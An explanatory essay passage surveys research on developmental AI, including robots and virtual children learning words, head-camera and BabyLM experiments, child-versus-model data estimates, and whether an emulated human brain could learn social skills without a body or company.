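DeeChee, a small humanoid robot at the University of Hertfordshire, learned from conversation. In *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*, Lyon, Nehaniv and Saunders (2012) wanted to model how babies of about 6 to 14 months move from babbling to their first word forms. They built in the ability to hear speech sounds, babble English-like syllables, take turns and react to praise. DeeChee had no information about where one word stopped and the next began.

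The robot, DeeChee, counted every syllable it could find in the teacher's speech. In "a red box", it counted "red" and "box", but also "re" and "ed". The more often it had heard a syllable, the more often it babbled it. If it had heard three syllables of the same type one, three and six times, it would choose them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. When the teacher praised it with words like "well done", the program picked one syllable from what DeeChee had just said and stored it as a word, which made the robot more likely to say it again.

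Thirty-four volunteers each taught DeeChee the names of colours and shapes in two four-minute sessions, and the robot started afresh with each volunteer. Some teachers praised almost anything, and one stopped teaching shapes and colours and talked about the fall of Constantinople. In total, DeeChee uttered 79 of the target words but stored only 25, mostly because the teachers hadn't noticed the others among the babble. It also stored 22 other real words, such as "this", and 55 syllables that weren't words.

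DeeChee began to say the right words because it had counted what it heard, which it could also have done from a recording. The praise, which was interactive feedback, led it to retain more mistakes than target words. Patient, attentive teachers would have done better, but a robot that learns from ordinary people has to cope with how they teach. DeeChee also learned only the sounds of words, so it could say "red" without connecting the word with the red block in front of it.

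Other researchers worked on the next steps. In *Exploring the acquisition and production of grammatical constructions through human-robot interaction* (2014), Hinaut, Petit and colleagues taught the same type of robot how the form of a sentence shows who did what to what. In 2025, Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology published a model that learned to connect short commands with the movements of a robot arm handling coloured blocks. They tested it on verb-noun pairs left out of its training, and it did much better when it had trained on a wider variety of other pairs. This is a small example of combining known words, as toddlers do when they first put two words together. However, the model learned from prepared examples rather than from people talking to it.

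### Virtual preschoolers

There is less evidence for virtual children. In 2009, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj described a virtual preschool where a young AI would learn and take tests, with areas for activities such as building with blocks. Goertzel's team had earlier demonstrated virtual dogs that learned tricks by watching a teacher's on-screen character and receiving rewards. But the team seems never to have published test results for an AI that had been through the preschool.

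BabyX, which Mark Sagar's group developed at the University of Auckland, is an animated infant with a very realistic face. Simulated brain circuits drive its expressions, and it watches and listens to the person in front of the screen. In demonstrations it learned to name pictures and acted upset when people ignored it. The published papers mainly explain how the system works, so most of the evidence that it learns comes from the demonstrations.

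In January 2024, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented Tong Tong, a virtual girl. The institute compared its abilities to those of a child of three or four, and in 2025 announced a version that it put at five or six. In one demonstration, Tong Tong found a cloth and wiped up spilled milk without being told to. The institute has published a proposed set of tests for such systems, but the ages it announced are not test results. If a virtual child talks fluently, its speech may also come from a component trained on text, and would then be weak evidence that it learns as a toddler does.

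### Why did these projects stop short of fluent speech?

Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, favour toddler-like AI, but concede that no project had fully got past the stage children reach at about two, before their speech is fluent. They blame the usual scientific practice of dividing a large problem into parts and studying each alone. A baby learns to see, move, talk and deal with people all at once, and progress in each helps with the others.

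Their example is a toddler whose father walks to a cupboard with his arms full of parcels. The toddler leaves some toy blocks, runs over and opens the door. To help, the child must understand what the father wants, realise that he needs both hands for the parcels, and know how doors work. A robot that had learned only about doors, or only about goals, couldn't help him.

Simpler explanations also fit. One is that the robots had very little data. DeeChee's most talkative teacher spoke 876 words, which by common estimates a child hears in two hours at most. Another is that DeeChee's learning method was limited. Its program could store only single syllables and couldn't represent their order or meaning, so even a year of teaching wouldn't have got it to speak in sentences.

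Slow hardware is a smaller part of the explanation. Counting syllables takes little computation, and a faster chip could not have shortened the four-second turns that the robot and its teacher took. A lack of computing power did hold back the large neural networks that work so well today, but it no longer prevents researchers from training a small model on a childhood's worth of words, which now takes hours.

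Language models are the strongest evidence against Stefik and Price's explanation, because they became fluent without learning to see, move and talk together. But they needed far more words than a child hears, so a learner with only a child's data may still have to combine several kinds of learning. Researchers have tested this by training modern networks on roughly what a child sees and hears.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

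Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and 37,500 transcribed utterances, recorded by a camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned passively, with nobody responding to it, and had no built-in rules about how words get their meanings.

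It learned by matching. One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another part did the same for each utterance. Training made the lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the formula for a later version. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 0.5 with "throw the ball" and 0.3 with each of three other utterances. The program divides each similarity by 0.07 and takes the exponential, which gives about 1,265 for the right utterance and 73 for each wrong one. The share of the right one is

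1,265 / (1,265 + 3 × 73) = 0.85,

and the penalty is −ln 0.85, or 0.16. If all four were equally similar, the share would be 0.25 and the penalty 1.39. Apart from the pictures, this is much like the penalty for predicting the next token.

In the test, the network received a word and had to choose the right picture from four, so guessing would give 25%. For 22 common words and pictures from the child's own surroundings, it was right 61.6% of the time. CLIP, a similar network that had learned from 400 million captioned pictures on the web, scored 66.7%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%.

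The network did much worse with pictures of single objects on a white background, which looked nothing like the child's home. It averaged 34.7% correct on 64 words, while CLIP got almost every one right. It also failed on some words that the child heard often. For example, it linked "hand" with sand because the family talked about hands mainly while the child was playing with sand. As with the apologies and the mild quarrels, the recordings gave the network no good way to tell the two apart.

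### More children and more hours

The result held for more than one child. Vong and Lake used about 500 hours of video from three children and tested a separate network on 41 words for each. The best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents were often recorded discussing things that weren't in view. Using about 3.5 times as much training data from the same child raised accuracy on the original 22 words only slightly, from 56.9% to 63.2%.

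Better methods have also brought modest gains. A system in *Objects Before Words* (2026), which first picks out the objects in a scene and follows them for a few moments, beat the 2024 network by 2.6 percentage points on a version of that network's test. One objection to such networks is that they go through the same recordings repeatedly, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answers this with a model that learned word meanings from a single pass through the video in its original order.

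A broader test gave a much less encouraging result. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from cameras worn by many young children. They tested the models on common words, rare words and grammar, with two options for each question. They also trained the same models on similar amounts of other material, and scored how well the words matched the pictures in each collection, from 0 to 1.

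| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Caption-writing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children's cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned pictures | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Guessing gives 50%, so on this test the models showed almost no learning from the children's recordings. The earlier networks probably looked better because their main test used common words and familiar rooms. Children learn well from this kind of material, so the models must either be missing something in it or lack something that children have.

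Lin and colleagues suggest that better models would use gaze, pointing and the effects of actions, and would remember what people were talking about a minute ago. Much of this can be seen or heard in a recording, so the failure is stronger evidence against present methods than against passive data.

So far, it also offers little support for learning everything together. Combining pictures with language almost never made the models better at language alone, and often made them worse. But a model that labels still frames is very different from a baby in a kitchen, and Stefik and Price could fairly say that nobody has yet tried what they have in mind.

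### A language model with a child's ration of words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, without camera footage. The text includes speech to children, film subtitles and children's stories. The challenge comes close to a pure test of what models can learn passively from a human-scale amount of language, although they may go through the text up to ten times.

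Machines built to learn like toddlers do well on grammar. In the usual test, a model is given a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, and should assign the correct one a higher probability. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score about 90%. GPT-2, an older design, reached only 75% on 100 million words, so the newer design scored higher with a tenth of the text. This supports the view that weak learning algorithms held the early robots back. Models trained on this much text still do little better than guessing on some rarer patterns, such as how to turn certain statements into questions.

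The results are worse for abilities closer to social skill. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether models recognise when someone breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying enough. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on about 2.8 million tokens of speech recorded in 20 families' homes. One model scored 67% on grammar but only 50% on everyday social, physical and spatial knowledge, no better than guessing. Models trained on simple dialogues written by GPT-4 improved more on such questions as the amount of text grew, perhaps because those dialogues include much of what families leave unsaid when everyone in the room can see it.

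Speech addressed to children doesn't clearly help the models either. Bazin and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-2 did equally well on grammar after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. They suggest that children may notice things that transcripts leave out, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

In 2025 the BabyLM challenge also had a category in which small models could learn from a larger model's responses. Mayer Martins and colleagues won it with a storytelling model, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) merged the category with the main ones, partly because none of its entries had beaten the best text-only models. This is some evidence that feedback isn't what these models lack most. But the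 feedback was text from another language model, and most of the tests measured language rather than how well a model interacts with others.

### Does a child get more data than a language model?

Feng and colleagues estimate that a young child gets 10⁷ to 10⁸ words in total and a modern language model gets 10¹² to 10¹³, which is between ten thousand and a million times as many.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 by counting bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds. LeCun assumed that the two optic nerves have two million fibres between them and that each carries 10 bytes a second:

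5.8 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has seen about 50 times as much data. In later talks, LeCun assumed one byte a second per fibre and a larger collection of text, which put both totals at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The estimate of a billion bits a second for all the senses would put the child's total several times higher than the first figure of about 10¹⁵ bytes.

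LeCun's calculation is a useful reminder that children learn from much more than words, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child can learn from them. A child who stares at the same ceiling for an hour receives hundreds of millions of bytes or more, almost all of them repeats. Children born blind receive nothing through the optic nerves, yet they learn to talk and understand other people.

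When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances in their head-camera data, the network still received every frame and every word, but it learned nothing about which words went with which frames. Text carries much more useful information per byte than video, because a writer has already picked out what mattered.

Counting words misleads in the other direction. When a child hears "careful, it's hot", there is usually a cup, a worried face and a hand reaching out to stop them, but a model that reads the same sentence gets only the words. So neither count can show whether people learn more efficiently than machines, or how much of the difference comes from feedback.

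### Choosing what to find out

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Laura Schulz argue that children learn so much from so little partly because they choose their own experiments. In 2007 Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. Children who had seen both levers pressed together couldn't tell which lever worked which toy, and they tended to keep playing with that box even when a new one was available. Children who had seen each lever work separately preferred the new box.

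Children seem to experiment on people too. In *The Scientist in the Crib* (1999), Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Patricia Kuhl describe toddlers who reach for something forbidden while watching their parent's face. In their view, these toddlers are finding out how their own desires differ from their parent's.

A supporter of passive data can reply that a recording preserves the results of these choices. A head camera turns when the child turns, so the film shows what the child wanted to look at, what they did to it and what their parents said next. Vong and colleagues agree that the child's actions, attention and social life indirectly helped their network, but add that it could not get other benefits of active learning. Lampinen and colleagues' networks even learned how to experiment by watching an expert do it.

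The reply works best for questions that every learner has to answer, such as which lever works which toy. It is weaker for confusions that other learners may not share, because the child in the film was investigating what that child didn't know. The child could probably already tell a hand from sand, so had no reason to do anything that would have corrected the network's confusion of the two. A child who did confuse them could hold up a clean hand at bath time and hear what a parent called it.

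## What could an emulated human mind learn without a body or company?

When the networks trained on head-camera footage failed, the cause could have been either the recordings or the networks. Testing a learner with a human brain would help show which, but raising a child on recordings alone would be unethical. The closest imaginable substitute is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. No one has emulated a human brain, so any answer has to come from what biologists and psychologists know about people and other animals.

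### Scanning a brain and running it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap for emulating a brain on a computer. Machines would slice a preserved brain and image it finely enough to show where its nerve cells connect. Software would trace the cells and estimate how each affects the others, and a computer would run the resulting model. The engineers would need to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but not how the whole brain produces a thought.

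The model would also need something to sense and act on. A body simulator would turn its nerve signals into movements and send sensations back, and an environment simulator would supply the surroundings. A robot could replace both. Sandberg and Bostrom thought video game technology was probably good enough for early tests, but that an emulated person might need a more convincing world to stay mentally well.

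*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a copy of someone's recorded behaviour, using the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. It would also have the person's social skills, because the scan would capture what they had learned from years of dealing with people, most of which nobody wrote down.

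### Flies come first

The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Work on insects is much further along. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by Google, the research campus HHMI Janelia and partners. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon connected it to video games such as Doom.

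These demonstrations are less impressive than they look. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The version that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained so heavily on one track that it couldn't cope with others, and it made little use of what it saw. The map shows how many connections run between two neurons, but not exactly how strong or fast they are.

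Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more careful attempt, which connects about 140,000 simulated neurons to a virtual body with 87 joints. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. But the engineers chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the leg movements.

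Eon's model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so it can't show what an emulation would learn, with or without company. Even a complete emulation of a fly might not reveal much about people, because flies' brains are wired very similarly to one another and that wiring explains much of their behavior. Mineault notes that learning plays a much larger part in the mammalian cortex.

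### An adult with a library

Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual requires the emulation to keep most of the person's memories and skills. An emulation of an adult that met this standard would already know not to ask what the wine cost. It could study records as any reader does, using a lifetime's experience to interpret them.

The anthropologist Ruth Benedict showed how much such a reader can learn. During the Second World War, she studied Japan for the American government without being able to go there. Her book *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946) became a classic, but Japanese critics objected that she had mistaken the attitudes of wartime militarists for those of the whole country. Unlike an isolated emulation, she could also question Japanese people living in the United States.

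Without a body or company, an emulated adult might soon become too impaired to read. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that depriving people of sensation or movement harms their thinking and perception within days, and they consider a body and communication important for an emulation's long-term functioning. Even with a body, an emulation of the brain alone might need months of subjective time to learn to move again, because people store part of their control over movement in the spinal cord.

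An emulated adult's charm would be no evidence that people can learn social skills from recordings, because the original person learned them with a body and among other people. Testing whether people can learn this way would require an emulated infant.

### An infant who has to grow up

An emulated newborn would have human drives and a human capacity to learn. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes argues that only some parts of the brain start out without useful content, and that even these have an innate structure and method of learning. But a baby also needs to grow, sleep, receive signals from its body and have someone look after it, and a collection of films provides none of these.

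A baby's brain roughly doubles in size in its first year. It forms huge numbers of new connections and later removes many of them, so a scan of a newborn captures a brain far from finished. Zanichelli and colleagues include the growth and pruning of connections in their minimum requirements for an emulation. If the software could only strengthen or weaken the connections in the original scan, the emulated infant might learn to recognise a voice but would probably never develop an adult's abilities.

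Growth also depends on what the baby sees, and recordings could provide some of that. Richard Le Grand and colleagues (2001) tested 14 people born with cataracts that blocked their sight until surgery at two to six months. After at least nine years of seeing, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the features. Films might prevent this kind of damage if the emulated infant had simulated eyes and saw enough faces early.

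Without sleep, an infant might forget most of what it watched. Sabine Seehagen and colleagues (2015) showed babies of six and twelve months how to take a mitten off a puppet. Only those who napped for at least half an hour within the next four hours remembered what to do. Keeping an emulated baby awake to watch more films could therefore make it remember less. Sleep may also help a baby learn about its body. Mark Blumberg and colleagues found that the limbs of sleeping newborn rats twitch, and that the resulting sensations activate the parts of the brain that deal with movement. An emulated infant without simulated limbs would not have these sensations.

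Bodily signals give a baby its first reasons to care about other people. An emulated baby without simulated blood sugar or hormones might never feel hungry, so it would have less reason to care who came when it cried. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the necessary body chemistry to be fairly simple to simulate compared with the brain. Touch matters too. In the 1950s, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two dummy mothers, one made of wire and one covered in cloth. The monkeys spent most of their time clinging to the cloth mother, even when only the wire one gave milk.

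For an infant raised on films, the lack of a responsive carer would probably do the most social damage, because the faces it saw would never react to it. In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let two-month-old babies and their mothers see each other over live video, and the babies smiled and cooed. When the researchers replayed a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier, the babies turned away or became upset. The study was very small, and later attempts to repeat it had mixed results.

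Harlow also raised monkeys in separate cages where they could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. Many stared blankly, rocked or bit themselves, and later had trouble getting on with other monkeys. They could at least call to their neighbours and get an answer, which an infant watching films could not. This and the evidence from Romanian institutions make it very likely that an emulated human infant raised only on recordings would grow up with severe social difficulties.

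If the emulated infant failed to learn social skills, the recordings might still contain the necessary information. Isolation might have damaged the infant's development, and a learner that isolation didn't harm might do well with the same recordings. Success would be far more informative, since it would show that human drives and recordings can be enough. But if the emulation could suffer, the experiment would be as cruel as doing the same to a child.

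### The slowness of people

An emulation might run much faster than a brain. At 1,000 times human speed, it could finish a ten-hour book in 36 seconds, but talking to people would feel painfully slow.

| What the emulation waits for | Outside time | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| A reply in conversation | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| The end of a chat | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| An answer to an email | 1 day | 2.7 years |
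| A friend's forgiveness | 1 month | 82 years |

Slowing the emulation down to human speed whenever it talks to someone would spare it the wait, but those conversations would then limit how much time the extra speed could save. Suppose a tenth of an 18-year upbringing has to be live contact with people. That part takes 1.8 years however fast the computer is, while the rest takes only six days at 1,000 times human speed. The whole upbringing goes about ten times faster, and a computer a million times faster than a brain would barely improve on that.

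Nobody knows how fast an emulation would run, because nobody knows how much detail it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of neurons sending each other simple pulses would take 10¹⁸ operations a second. Adding the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell raises this to 10²², and adding its chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. If the number of operations were the only limit, Colossus 2 could run the simplest version at about 1,000 times human speed and the most detailed at about a ten-thousandth of human speed. At the slower speed, a two-second reply would take about five hours. Zanichelli and colleagues add that memory and the connections between chips now limit such simulations more than processing power does.

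### Could emulations keep each other company?

Emulations running at the same speed could talk to each other without waiting. Emulated adults would also already know human language and customs, unlike copies of a system that have to invent conventions from nothing. At 1,000 times human speed, a few of them could raise an emulated infant to age 18 in less than a week. The infant could grow up without any contact with the outside world and still learn from carers who responded to what it did, rather than from recordings alone.

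The company would have to be varied. Fifty copies of one adult would have the same memories and sense of humour, at least at first. An infant that grew up among them might get on very well with that person but struggle to understand anyone else.

Infants might help each other somewhat even without adults. Anna Freud and Sophie Dann (1951) described six orphans who had been together in the Terezín concentration camp since they were babies, looked after by a succession of adults. When they arrived in England at about three, they were devoted to each other but often hostile to the staff. They gradually came to trust the adults and learned English. In 1972, Stephen Suomi and Harlow reported that monkeys isolated for their first six months recovered most of their normal social behaviour after months with younger monkeys. Emulated infants would still need someone to look after them, and they might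 need several years and new arrivals to develop a language, as the children in Managua did.

An isolated society of emulations could also grow apart from the people outside. At 1,000 times human speed, it would go through a thousand years of history in one outside year. Few English speakers today can read the English of a thousand years ago, and manners have changed at least as much. The emulations might become very skilled at dealing with each other but worse at dealing with anyone else. Stored recordings could slow this drift, much as records of human games kept Diplodocus compatible with human players, but they would show people only as they were when the isolation began.

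### Blocks, YouTube and a reply button

The same questions apply to an AI that uses the brain's methods of learning without copying any particular brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that such a system could go from "birth" to an adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks. Two weeks is 336 hours, so a single learner would get about three minutes of live contact for each day of an 18-year childhood. Byrnes expects developers to split the training across many processors running in parallel, but this wouldn't make a friendship develop any faster.

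Byrnes also argued that a correct and complete theory of the human cortex would let a simulation do everything the cortex does, including founding and running huge companies. A commenter objected that even the correct algorithm would need a rich environment and people to imitate. A human brain takes some five to fifteen years, and a great deal of work by adults, to become useful.

Byrnes replied that clever, energetic people don't need anyone to push them through school. They can teach themselves mathematics or programming from a library or the internet, and email an expert if they get stuck. The commenter answered that these people had still learned language and many other things by imitating adults. The commenter knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who had grown up without human company.

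Byrnes then changed the post to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into such a simulation. He agreed that a programmer would have to provide a suitable environment, but didn't think this would be hard. He guessed that a system with the right algorithm and rewards would probably become capable if it had existing simulated tasks, such as moving around and stacking blocks, and unrestricted two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube. He wasn't claiming that this would make it safe.

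With two-way access, the system can ask questions and get answers, so Byrnes in effect concedes that it would have interactive feedback and denies only that this feedback is hard to supply. He didn't say whether the system would fail if it could read and watch but never reply. But his example of how people learn from each other depends on a reply. When someone says something he doesn't understand, he says "huh?" and waits for an explanation, rather than repeating it as a system trained by imitation might.

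Byrnes is probably right that a programmer could easily supply this kind of contact, but it is less clear whether it would be enough to teach social skill. Strangers online can explain a joke or object to a rude remark, but few would put up with a learner for years as a parent does. Byrnes also assumes that the system has the right rewards, and he and Viteri disagreed about how much of that a designer has to build in.

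### How much applies to other kinds of machine?

Much of what an emulated infant would need is specific to animals. A language model doesn't need sleep to keep what it learned in pretraining, and it can learn a great deal about false beliefs and white lies without anyone comforting it. So although a human infant raised on films would probably fail to learn social skills, this is poor evidence that a language model must fail too.

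The human case is more relevant to machines that learn the way the brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but have hardly explored which training signals should drive learning. It suggests that evolution gave the brain many specific signals that help an animal learn what it needs to know. A brain-like AI might need an equivalent of a baby's interest in people, but it could have that interest without bodily needs such as milk or sleep.
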